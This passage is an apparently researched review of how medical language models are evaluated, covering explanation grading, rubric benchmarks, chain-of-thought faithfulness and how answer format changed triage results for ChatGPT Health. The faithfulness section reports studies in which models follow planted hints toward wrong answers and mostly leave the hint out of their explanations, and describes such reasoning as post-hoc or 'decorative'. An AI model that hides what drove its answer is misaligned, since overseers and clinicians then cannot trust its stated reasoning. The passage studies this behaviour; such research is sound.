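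The models' ranking changed more in MediQAl. DeepSeek-V3 beat GPT-4o on single-answer multiple-choice questions, 63.3% to 61.0%, but scored only 52.2 in free text against GPT-4o's 68.8. The judge gave zero to any answer the marking program couldn't parse, so formatting may account for some of DeepSeek's lost marks.

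## Does grading the explanation reveal the reasoning?

Grading the explanation should distinguish a model that infers ALS but can't name a gene from one that diagnoses a stroke. How well this works depends on how the grader marks the explanation and how closely the explanation reflects the way the model reached its answer.

### Three ways to mark the same reply

Suppose a model answers the ALS item with "His wasted arm and stiff leg point to motor neurone disease, so the mutation is in SOD1." This reply gives a brief reason and is correct, since motor neurone disease is another name for ALS.

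The easiest way to mark it is to measure its similarity to a reference text. Suppose the reference is "Damage at both levels suggests ALS, which SOD1 mutations can cause." The correct reply contains only one of those eleven words, "SOD1". A wrong reply, "Damage at both levels suggests a stroke, which SOD1 mutations can cause", contains ten. Newer similarity measures compare meanings and would score the correct reply higher, but they don't check whether one statement follows from another.

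A judge model can instead check the reply for reasoning steps an expert has listed. An expert might list four: the arm signs show damage to the nerve cells that run from the spinal cord, the leg signs show damage to those that run from the brain, the two together suggest ALS, and SOD1 mutations cause some inherited ALS. The reply names ALS and links it to SOD1 but doesn't explain what the signs mean, so it scores 2 out of 4.

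A rubric lists points to include or avoid, each with a weight. This one might give 8 points for naming the disease, 6 for explaining the two levels of damage and 4 for advising genetic counselling before relatives take a test. It might subtract 9 for telling the family that every relative will develop ALS. The score is the points earned divided by the positive points available, so an answer that only names the disease scores 8/18, or 0.44. If it also included the false warning, it would score (8 − 9)/18, or −0.06. The rubric gives credit for advice that has nothing to do with the diagnosis, and the list of steps rewards including details that one neurologist would leave out when talking to another.

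### Marking against an expert's steps

*Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Xie et al., 2025) introduces MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 questions for comparing ways of grading explanations. The questions come from ten existing collections, including MedQA, MedMCQA and MedXpertQA, and medical experts picked ones that need several reasoning steps. Two physicians independently wrote out the steps for each question, and a third settled disagreements. Twelve models answered the questions and explained their answers, and experts scored each explanation by the share of the necessary steps it contained.

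| Grading method | Correlation with the experts' scores |
|---|---|
| Similarity to a reference text (five measures) | −0.17 to 0.45 |
| Judge model without the experts' steps | 0.01 to 0.27 |
| Judge model with the experts' steps | 0.68 to 0.87 |

Without the steps, the judge scored every model between 0.82 and 0.91, so its scores barely distinguished good explanations from bad ones. With the steps, it gave the best model 0.77 and the worst 0.48, close to the experts' scores of 0.76 and 0.45. Grading took the judge about five hours on average, compared with 62 for the experts.

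Some of this agreement comes from the design, because the experts were looking for the same steps as the judge. The correlation shows that a judge model can find a given step in a text much as a doctor would, but not that finding the steps measures reasoning.

A judge can also be lenient despite a high correlation. Zhou and colleagues had other judges score Llama 3.3 70B's explanations. The larger judges gave average scores of 0.52 to 0.55, while three small ones gave 0.70 to 0.89. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, therefore call the MedThink-Bench correlation promising but not settled. They cite an audit of 21 judge models in which raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than agreement corrected for chance.

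Ranking models by their explanations gave a very different order from ranking them by their answers. MedGemma 27B scored highest on explanations (0.77) but chose the right answer only 38.4% of the time, while OpenAI's o3 had the most right answers, 69.2%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models can give mostly sound explanations for wrong answers and flawed explanations for right ones.

Both happen, but they probably don't explain such a large reversal. An explanation with three-quarters of the necessary steps should usually lead to the right answer, so 38.4% looks too low. The program that extracted the final answers searched for fixed patterns and may have missed some of MedGemma's. OpenAI hides o3's full reasoning, so the graders saw only the explanation in its reply. The score counts the expert steps an explanation contains and subtracts nothing for false statements, so it favours models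 that write more.

The same caution applies to MedGuideX, a small model trained on clinical guidelines. *MedGuideX* (2026) reports that the model recovered 62.8% of the reasoning steps clinicians had written for a set of published cases, compared with 50.8% for GPT-5.

The method is more useful for single answers. In one MedThink-Bench question, a man in hospital after a stroke develops a chest infection a week into his stay, and the model has to name the likely bacterium. Llama 3.3 70B chose *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, but the answer is *Staphylococcus aureus*. Its explanation included two of the three expert steps, that the man had a bacterial infection and that he had caught it in hospital. The missing step was that *S. aureus* is the most common cause in patients like him. That step is a single fact, so the explanation shows a failure of recall, which can't be seen from the wrong letter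 alone. It can't be seen from the score of 2/3 either, because a model that knew the fact but overlooked the hospital stay could get the same score.

### Scoring facts and inference separately

*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) proposes a separate score for each ability. GPT-4o first splits an explanation into *t* steps. It then looks up the medical fact in each step in a collection of textbooks and decides whether the two agree. The share that agree is the Knowledge Index:

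Knowledge Index = (steps that agree with the textbooks) / *t*

The other score, information gain, measures how much each step reduces uncertainty about the right answer. A separate small model reads the question and the explanation up to step *i*, and the researchers record the probability *P* that it gives to the correct answer. They convert this to perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each point. For an answer of *N* tokens,

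PPL = *P*^(−1/*N*)

Information gain is the average fall in perplexity per step:

Information gain = (1/*t*) × Σ (PPLᵢ₋₁ − PPLᵢ)

Everything in this sum cancels except the first and last terms, which leaves

Information gain = (PPL₀ − PPLₜ) / *t*

Information gain therefore depends only on the perplexity of the right answer before and after the explanation and on the number of steps, which makes it closer to a measure of efficiency than of valid inference. If an explanation of the ALS case lowers the perplexity from 8 to 2 in three steps, it scores 2. If another explanation achieves the same drop in six steps, it scores 1, even if the extra steps are sound and useful to a reader. A step can also lower the perplexity by stating something false that happens to point to the right answer, or by just naming SOD1.

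Across versions of two 7-billion-parameter models, the Knowledge Index correlated more strongly with accuracy than information gain did on four of five medical benchmarks. On PubMedQA, the correlations were 0.90 for the Knowledge Index and 0.47 for information gain. On MedQA and MedXpertQA, both were above 0.9. When scores were averaged over the benchmarks, the correlations were 0.998 for the Knowledge Index and about 0.7 for information gain. The researchers conclude that most medical benchmarks demand knowledge more than reasoning.

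These correlations are weak evidence for that claim, though it may be true of MedMCQA. They come from a few closely related models, and a measure that penalises long explanations could correlate poorly with accuracy even if reasoning mattered a lot. The PubMedQA result is also odd, because the dataset's abstracts supply most of the facts a model needs.

The study then compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples, with reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own explanations and gets a reward when the final answer is right. These are the average medical scores.

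| Training | Knowledge Index | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 0.39 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 63.4 | 0.22 |
| Reinforcement learning | 60.2 | 0.42 |

The researchers interpret this as fine-tuning adding knowledge at the expense of reasoning, but the fine-tuned model may have reasoned just as well at greater length. Adding 77% more steps without changing the explanation's overall effect would lower information gain from 0.39 to 0.22, and the researchers note that the fine-tuned model wrote redundant steps.

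The rise in the Knowledge Index under reinforcement learning is harder to dismiss, because this training supplies few new facts. In one example, a model was asked which chemotherapy drug had damaged a patient's hearing and how the drug works. After fine-tuning alone, it chose carboplatin and gave the wrong mechanism. With reinforcement learning added, it correctly identified cisplatin and its mechanism. The researchers suggest that the reward trains a model to avoid lines of reasoning that contain false facts. If so, a higher Knowledge Index doesn't always mean that a model has more medical knowledge.

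### Do HealthBench's rubrics reward facts or inference?

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, uses rubrics to grade replies in realistic health conversations. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese counterpart, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the scoring, which works like the ALS rubric above. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, and GPT-4.1 decides whether the reply meets it. The final score is the average over all conversations, with a negative average counted as zero.

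The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1's verdicts matched doctors' about as well as doctors matched one another. But the physicians' verdicts cover only 34 criteria shared between conversations, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which used HealthBench to grade Google's AI search summaries. In the sample it graded, 85% of the criteria were specific to one conversation, and these are the most likely to depend on the details of a case.

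*Position* (2026), which argues that medical AI neglects treatment outcomes, examined the grading criteria in HealthBench Professional, a newer version of HealthBench built on clinicians' questions. Of the 1,135 criteria, 150 concerned matters such as formatting. A language model found supporting guideline passages for 881 (89%) of the other 985. Most of the criteria therefore reward statements that a model could have memorised from a guideline.

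Whether a model can earn rubric points through recall alone depends on the conversation. Suppose a criterion awards points for urgent referral to a neurologist, as a guideline on ALS might advise. The model only has to remember that advice if the doctor's question names ALS, but it must first suspect the disease if the question instead describes a wasted arm and a stiff leg. The criterion tests recall in the first case and can test inference in the second, but the rubric score does not distinguish between them.

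People who use HealthBench Professional also describe it differently. *InclusionMed* (2026), a collection of healthcare benchmarks, files it under "reasoning". OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* lists the qualities as accuracy, safety, communication, context awareness, completeness and appropriate escalation.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports HealthBench Professional scores of 43.7 for physicians' replies, 48.1 for GPT-5.4, and 59.0 for the same model inside OpenAI's product for clinicians. The physicians may have scored lower because their replies were less complete. Doctors tend to write briefly. In *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, experts' answers averaged 94 words, while models typically wrote 200 to 500. HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length, but a doctor who leaves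 out an obvious point still gets no credit for it. The doctors' lower score is therefore poor evidence that they reason worse.

When points are simply added up, a reply can also make up for a serious omission with small merits. Jiang and colleagues describe an experiment with five difficult clinical scenarios in which models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of those essential for safety. *WHBench* addresses this problem by penalizing unsafe content much more heavily than poor formatting. *ClinConsensus* gives no credit to a reply that meets too few of its 30 criteria. Both changes make the scores more useful for judging safety, but they don't separate recall from reasoning.

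The rubric in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model* (2026) comes closer to revealing the reasoning. Its "validity" scale measures whether the evidence available at each point supports the next step. A reply that states true facts about ALS but draws a conclusion they don't support would score lower on this scale.

### What a wrong answer's explanation shows

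Reading the explanations can show where an answer went wrong. Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025), in *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, studied what DeepSeek R1 wrote while answering 100 MedQA questions. The model got 93 right. In five of the seven errors, it identified the disease, side effect or enzyme correctly but failed at a later step. For example, it recognised that a man's leg had lost its blood supply but chose surgery, when the next step was heparin, a drug that stops clots growing. In another question, it identified hexokinase but was wrong about how fast the enzyme can work.

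The hexokinase error is a false statement of fact, but the heparin error is harder to classify. The model may not have learned that heparin comes first, or it may have learned the rule and failed to apply it. The full text of its reasoning doesn't show which happened, and the expert who annotated InstructGPT's answers faced the same problem.

In the sixth case, about a vomiting baby, R1 reasoned to the correct option but then gave the letter of a different one. Multiple-choice scoring counts this as a medical error. Moëll and colleagues argue that clinicians should see both the reasoning and the answer, since anyone who read the reasoning would have found the correct diagnosis.

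They also found that wrong answers came with longer reasoning, averaging 8,118 characters compared with 3,648 for correct answers, and suggest treating length as a warning sign. This finding is tentative because there were only seven wrong answers, and harder questions would lead to both longer reasoning and more errors.

Studying only the errors can't reveal right answers reached for bad reasons. The researchers judged the reasoning behind the correct answers to be sound, but they described it in far less detail. Zhou and colleagues found a case in which flawed reasoning led to the right answer. Jiang and colleagues cite a test of 21 models on 29 standard cases, where the models were best at the final diagnosis and worst at listing the diseases to consider. A model that settles on one disease too early can still be right, and it will get full credit on a test that marks only the final diagnosis.

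### Did the explanation produce the answer?

So far, the grader has treated the explanation as a record of the model's reasoning. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that it often isn't. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what led to the answer. Among other things, changing an important step should change the answer, and the explanation should include every important cause. In their simplest example, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using stored patterns for numbers of about that size, but when asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. By their count, 14 of 35 recent medical AI papers rely on written reasoning to show how a model reached its answer.

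The clearest medical evidence comes from planted hints. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions, each with an added line naming a wrong option as correct. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it about half the time. The hint had clearly changed the answers, so explanations that left it out were unfaithful.

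Another method is to remove the details an explanation cites and see whether the answer changes. Afolabi and colleagues had the models quote the part of the question behind each step, then blanked out one quotation at a time. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test on six models with 150 MedQA questions in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*. Of the clinical concepts the models cited, 23.3% changed the answer when removed. The figure was 21% for correct answers and 40% for incorrect ones. Bolla and colleagues take this as a sign that models reach right answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

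A good doctor could produce the same pattern. If someone blanks out the Babinski sign in the ALS vignette, the stiff leg still points to damage in the same nerve cells, and the doctor will still diagnose ALS. Well-written cases contain several clues to the same conclusion, so a test-taker who understands the case should reach the same answer without one of them. A test-taker who is guessing may switch answers after any small edit, which would make wrong answers look more "faithful" than right ones.

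When Afolabi and colleagues removed steps, average accuracy fell for all three models, so the removals spoiled more answers than they repaired. They report that removing steps improved answers more often than it harmed them, but their rate of improvement covers only the questions a model first got wrong, which were just 8 of the 100 for ChatGPT. Bolla and colleagues found that pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. The measure probably counts different wordings of one idea as different ideas, because even a single model's repeated answers to the same question shared only 3% to 13% of their concepts.

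In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on four medical benchmarks, editing both the questions and the explanations. When asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, Llama 3.1 8B correctly chose acetazolamide. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", the model gave the same answer and its explanation still discussed the acute illness. In 73% of such edits across the open models, the explanation did not reflect the change and the answer stayed the same.

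Keeping the answer was usually reasonable, because two clinicians judged that almost none of the edits they reviewed made the original answer clearly wrong. An explanation can also take a new detail into account without repeating it. But the other two tests also suggest that accuracy depended little on the written explanation. Deleting, reordering or altering steps in a model's explanation left accuracy within 1.6 points for 11 of the 14 models. Nine open models did about as well answering directly as explaining first, with a median difference of 0.4 points.

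Xu and colleagues call such explanations "decorative", meaning that they don't determine the answer. Their results are strongest for small open models and for questions that need little working out. A model that can recall which nerve is involved in meralgia paraesthetica doesn't need intermediate steps, so we shouldn't expect damaged steps to change its answer. The damaged explanations also came with the original question, so a model could ignore them and solve it again. The study didn't score recall and reasoning questions separately, which might have shown whether explanations affect the answer more when a case needs inference.

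A model can also recall an explanation. "Signs in the arm and leg at different levels suggest ALS" is standard teaching, and a model may have read hundreds of versions of it. A model that has memorised both the answer to a MedBullets item and the expert's explanation would score well on both. Asking for reasons therefore gives the model more to memorise but doesn't remove the problem of memorisation.

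### A justification that a doctor can check

An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. A neurologist who recognises ALS at a glance can justify the diagnosis afterwards, and a colleague can check that justification against the patient's signs without knowing what went through the neurologist's mind. Jiang and colleagues take this view of models, treating rubrics as measures of "expressed" reasoning that don't show how the model produced its answer. Barez and colleagues also want people to keep using written reasoning for communication and monitoring, provided nobody takes it as proof of how a model works.

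Grading explanations helps only if the reader can spot a bad one. When Afolabi and colleagues showed models' replies to real patients' questions to five physicians and ten members of the public, the physicians rated some models clearly above others, while the public rated all three models about equally well. Even experts can struggle to spot bad explanations. *CLExEval* (2026) gradually hid information from models and collected 5,600 expert annotations of the results. The explanations could remain persuasive as the diagnoses became less precise. Judge models approved many of the answers that experts agreed were wrong, and one approved all of them.

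A doctor grading an explanation can check whether its facts are true and whether its conclusion follows from them, which a multiple-choice answer alone doesn't allow. But grading can't reveal a cause that the explanation leaves out. For example, if a doctor suggests the wrong diagnosis to a model, the model may argue fluently for it without showing that it was following the suggestion.

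## How does answer format change the verdict on a model that advises patients?

A patient who asks a chatbot about a tight chest mostly wants to know how soon to see a doctor. Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care, and a model under-triages when it recommends slower care than a patient needs. In 2026, two research teams reached different conclusions about how often models under-triage, partly because they collected the models' answers in different formats.

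### A headline based on four vignettes

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) began the tests they report in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 cases in two versions each, one with only the patient's symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and blood tests. Three physicians decided how urgent each of these 60 vignettes was. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters:

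- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

For half of the vignettes, the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring letters.

The researchers ran each vignette under 16 conditions that combined four factors: the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's gender (man or woman), whether the vignette included a remark that might sway the model, such as someone playing down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to care, such as a lack of insurance. This produced 960 answers. The prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, explain itself briefly, choose a letter and state its confidence. It had to choose even if it would normally ask the patient a question first.

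ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of the emergencies. *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), an announcement from the researchers' hospital group, Mount Sinai, describes this as more than half of the cases that needed emergency care. But D (emergency care) was the only accepted answer for just four vignettes, which covered two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (acid build-up in the blood).

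| Vignette | Under-triaged answers |
|---|---|
| Asthma, with test results | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| Total | 33 of 64 |

A peer reviewer pointed out that 16 versions of one asthma case provide much less evidence than 16 different emergencies would. During the review, Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested ChatGPT Health on strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, and it got all 128 answers right. Including these would lower the under-triage rate to 17% (33 of 192). Neither this rate nor the original one is an estimate of how often the product misses emergencies in practice, because both depend on which illnesses the researchers chose.

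The written explanations show that, in these failures, ChatGPT Health worked out much of what was wrong but misjudged how urgently the patient needed care. The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. In the version with test results, the carbon dioxide in the patient's blood was slightly high. People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast enough to lower it, so a high level suggests that they are tiring. ChatGPT Health mentioned this warning sign but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In the ketoacidosis case, it named the disease correctly but sometimes advised waiting a day or two, although Ramaswamy and colleagues say that even mild ketoacidosis is an emergency. It did this only when it had the test results, and it cited the normal ones as reassuring.

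The same reviewer objected to making the model answer with a letter, since it might hedge or answer differently in its own words. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that a fixed format gives reproducible results and reduces subjective interpretation, and they added the restriction to the paper's limitations. They also argued that 51.6% was probably a lower bound on the real error rate, because real patients would describe their symptoms less clearly. OpenAI objected that the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, according to Pulse, a news site for health professionals.

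### One asthma case with and without letters

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies that tested these objections. For the first, language models wrote 17 new scenarios under a physician's direction, including an asthma attack that needed emergency care. The researchers gave the asthma case to five models 25 times in each format, keeping the medical content the same.

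| Model | Chose emergency care, forced letter | Recommended emergency care, free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 16% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

Three models always recommended emergency care when they answered in their own words, but rarely or never chose it from the list. The other instructions in the original prompt, such as the ban on clarifying questions, had no comparable effect.

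These results are striking, but they come from one case. Requiring a letter answer also wasn't enough to cause the failure alone. When the researchers presented the asthma attack as a brief message from a patient, all five models chose the emergency letter every time, though each model had only five runs.

Across all 17 scenarios, accuracy rose from 63.6% with the exam-style prompt to 70.1% with patient-style messages and free-text answers. The two setups differed in several ways, including the background instructions to the model, so the comparison can't show how much of the rise came from removing the answer letters.

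### The original vignettes in four formats

The second study is a closer test of the original result because it used all 60 of the original vignettes, though only in the version with a white male patient, no remark that might sway the answer and no obstacle to care. The researchers had a language model reword each vignette as a patient might write it, without adding or removing facts. A physician compared the rewrites with the originals, and the researchers replaced eight that had changed the content or made the case sound more or less urgent. Six models answered, and two judge models converted the free-text answers to letter choices.

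| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Answers the key accepts | Under-triage on the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with all the original instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time, free-text answers did slightly worse than letter answers. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that this reversal undercuts their claim, in an earlier version of the paper, that natural conversation "rescues" triage.

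The fall from 81.8% to 78.7% is about two vignettes out of 60. The statistical tests also did not account for all six models answering the same vignettes, so the evidence for a small penalty is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.02 suggests. With the original wording, removing the letters made no clear difference to overall accuracy.

The results also bear on the claim that 51.6% was a lower bound. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a physician's commentary written before the replications, Ranji similarly argued that models do well with a classic case presentation but may be unsafe with unstructured or incomplete information. Accuracy in the second study was highest when the questions used patients' wording and the model had to answer with a letter, so informal language doesn't seem to be a problem in itself. But the rewrites kept every fact, including the acidity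 of the patient's blood, so they did not test what happens when a patient leaves something out.

### Turning advice into a letter

Format mattered far more on the four emergency vignettes. When models answered patients' messages in free text, they under-triaged 50% of the time, close to the original headline rate. All of the under-triaged answers were scored as C.

For the ketoacidosis vignette without test results, models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones now, see a doctor today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. "Today" is sooner than C's "within 24 to 48 hours" but later than D's "now", and the scale has no option between the two. The judges were instructed to score the main recommendation and ignore what the patient should do if things changed, so they often chose C.

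The choice of judge could matter as much as the choice of format. For the same ketoacidosis vignette in its original wording, one judge classified one of six free-text answers as recommending emergency care, while the other classified five that way. The under-triage rate for those six answers was therefore 83% under the first judge and 17% under the second.

A keyword search suggests that 60% of all free-text answers to the patients' messages made the advice to go to hospital depend on something the model didn't know, such as a blood sugar reading. In 37%, the model asked the patient at least one question. A nurse on a telephone helpline would also ask, but the test ended after one reply, so the model never got the missing information.

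Fraile Navarro and colleagues write that the same advice counts as C in free text and D as a letter. They concede elsewhere in the paper that their experiment can't establish this, because the models wrote a new answer for each format. A model that chose D might have written "see a doctor today" in free text, or having to choose a letter might have made it more cautious. The second possibility would matter to a patient with ketoacidosis, who could get worse while waiting for an appointment. Researchers could distinguish the two possibilities by having each model choose a letter for advice it had already written.

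The original study provides some evidence on this point because ChatGPT Health had to write an explanation along with its letter. In the under-triaged asthma answers that Ramaswamy and colleagues quote, it recommended "prompt" medical attention and wrote that the patient didn't seem to be in immediate danger. These explanations agree reasonably well with the letter C, so the letter doesn't seem to have hidden better advice.

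A letter also combines an estimate of the danger with a decision about how much risk to accept. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) tries to separate the two by asking models for the probability that a patient needs emergency care and, separately, for a triage decision. If missing an emergency is *r* times as bad as an unnecessary trip to hospital, the model should send a patient whenever the probability *p* satisfies

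*p* × *r* > 1 − *p*

which is the same as *p* > 1 / (1 + *r*). Suppose two models both give the asthma patient a 10% chance of needing emergency care. A model that treats a missed emergency as 19 times worse should send anyone above 5%, so it will choose D. A model that treats it as four times worse should send only those above 20%, so it will choose C. The two models agree about the patient's condition, and a developer who tried to fix the second one by teaching it more about asthma might not change its answer.

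### Is the answer key right?

A physician on the replication team, who didn't know how the judges had scored the answers, reviewed 23 free-text answers and rated 20 of them safe. The physician's preferred level of urgency matched the original answer key in only six of 15 disputed cases. The three physicians who produced the key had agreed closely, so one physician's disagreement on a deliberately difficult sample isn't enough to overturn it.

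There is a more specific reason to doubt the answer key for the asthma vignette without test results. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that the original researchers deleted the measurements to make the symptoms-only vignettes but kept the same answers. That removed the high carbon dioxide level, one of the best reasons for choosing D (emergency care). Deleting measurements from a case can leave it with several fair answers, just as deleting the options from an exam question can. Across all four formats, the six models chose emergency care in at most a third of their answers to this vignette.

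### Do the replications clear ChatGPT Health?

ChatGPT Health wasn't available in their region, so Fraile Navarro and colleagues compared their six models with its published answers to the same 60 vignettes. ChatGPT Health scored 80.0%, close to the six models' 81.8%, and under-triaged one of the four emergencies (25%). They argue that the fair comparison for their 16.7% is this 25%, which is based on the same version of each vignette, rather than the 51.6%.

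But that comparison overstates how well ChatGPT Health did. The symptoms-only asthma vignette had 16 versions, and the replication used the only one that ChatGPT Health got right.

When the six models had to choose a letter for the asthma vignette with test results, in its original wording, all 12 of their answers were D. ChatGPT Health answered C to the same version, and to 13 of the 16 versions overall. The format can't explain this difference because it was the same for all of them. The log for the original study lists a version of GPT-5 mini as the model behind ChatGPT Health, so ChatGPT Health may have failed because it ran on a smaller model, or because of how OpenAI had set up the product.

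The replication also left out the remarks that might sway a model. In a smaller test with the original prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 was given a ketoacidosis case without test results. It chose emergency care in all eight versions without such a remark, but in only one of the eight with one. ChatGPT Health chose emergency care in all 16. Testing a single standard version of each vignette can therefore miss a serious weakness.

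So the 51.6% figure doesn't describe language models in general, and much of it comes from one illness, but ChatGPT Health does seem to have handled that illness badly in January 2026. Ramaswamy and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply to the replications.

Newer models still under-triage some serious cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports under-triage in 4 of 50 high-risk answers about breathing problems from ChatGPT-5.5, 8 of 50 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 of 50 from Grok 4.1. Graders had a separate category for answers with no explicit recommendation, so they didn't have to assign an urgency level to every vague reply.

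### Where the format takes effect inside a model

Requiring a model to answer with a letter might change how it represents the patient's case while reading it, or only how it turns the case into an answer. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) investigated this in three small open models, Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B, using the same 60 vignettes.

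As a model reads, it represents the text internally as lists of numbers. The researchers trained a simple program, called a linear probe, to predict from these numbers whether the answer key accepted emergency care for a vignette. Given one vignette of each kind, the probe ranked them correctly 95% to 100% of the time. It did about equally well whether the model had to answer with a letter or in free text. Predictions were less accurate at the last token before the model wrote its letter.

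They also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal numbers into thousands of features, each tending to respond to a recognisable kind of text. The medical features they had identified were active during the vignette in both formats, but inactive just before the answer letter. At that point, features that responded most strongly to the answer instructions accounted for over 91% of the direct influence on the letter in the two Gemma models.

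These results suggest that the format takes effect close to when the model chooses an answer, not while it reads the case. With patients' wording, free text raised Gemma 3 4B's accuracy by 17 points but lowered Gemma 3 12B's by 10 and Qwen's by 7, although the Qwen difference could easily be chance. The researchers tried every possible assignment of letters to options and found that a preference for particular letters couldn't explain the format effect.

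A successful probe shows that the model contains information about urgency, but not that the model uses it. The probe's accuracy may also be inflated, because the researchers tested it on each vignette after training it on the other 59, which would usually include the other version of the same case. Its score could have come from similarities between the two versions of the ketoacidosis case, for example, rather than from a general signal of urgency.

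The low activity of the medical features is less surprising than it sounds, since the text just before the answer letter is about how to answer, not about medicine. The researchers tracked only three medical features in each layer of a model, and the autoencoders reproduce the model's internal numbers imperfectly. In Gemma 3 12B, the pattern held only in the later layers. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that the two formats may also differ in ways they didn't measure. All three models are much smaller than those in the triage dispute, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.2's failures with the asthma case had the same cause.

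### When the model has to ask the questions

In every format so far, someone else has already chosen which details to give the model. The man with ALS might tell a chatbot that his leg feels stiff and he keeps falling. He wouldn't report a Babinski sign, and he might not mention his relatives' muscle problems unless the chatbot asked about his family.

In *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tested models that had to gather the details themselves. They turned 2,000 vignettes, mostly from MedQA, into simulated consultations. A language model played the patient and answered questions from the vignette in everyday language. The model under test asked questions until it was ready to make a diagnosis. GPT-4's scores follow.

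| What GPT-4 received | With four options | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| The full vignette | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| A conversation with the simulated patient | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| Only the patient's first description | 52.0% | 13.3% |
| A summary of the conversation | 66.9% | 27.2% |

GPT-4's score fell 33 points when the answer options were removed, much as the newer models' scores did on exam questions. It fell another 22 points when a conversation replaced the vignette.

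The summaries help to explain the second loss. They put everything the patient had revealed into one paragraph, so the model no longer had to piece it together from scattered replies. This restored only about 4 of the 19 points of accuracy lost in conversation when the questions had answer options, and less than 1 of the 22 lost in free text. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from details that never emerged or that became vaguer in everyday language, rather than from the difficulty of piecing replies together.

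Unlike a vignette, a conversation tests whether a model asks the right questions. Choosing those questions takes both recall and reasoning. The model has to consider ALS before it has a reason to ask about weakness in a second limb, and it has to recall that some cases run in families before it asks about relatives.

These scores are outdated, since GPT-4 is long out of date and the other models in the study were even weaker. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* reports another fall in accuracy when conversations replaced vignettes, using questions from neurosurgery board exams. Neither result shows how large the gap is for the best models of late 2026.

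### When people ask the model

Simulated patients use a complete file to answer whatever they are asked. Real people may not know which symptoms matter, and they have to understand the advice and decide whether to follow it.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 UK adults and had each imagine being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios. Participants had to name the conditions they thought were relevant and choose one of five actions, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, such as an internet search.

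When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversations with participants, they did so about 69% of the time (a simple average across the three models). Participants then included a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. The first drop occurred because the models didn't get the necessary information, and the second, larger drop because participants didn't pick out the right suggestion.

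Part of the final drop comes from the scoring, which counted an answer as correct if it included any relevant condition and so favored longer lists. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, while participants listed 1.33. Participants also didn't choose well among the suggestions, since 38.7% of the conditions they listed were correct, compared with 34.0% of those the models mentioned.

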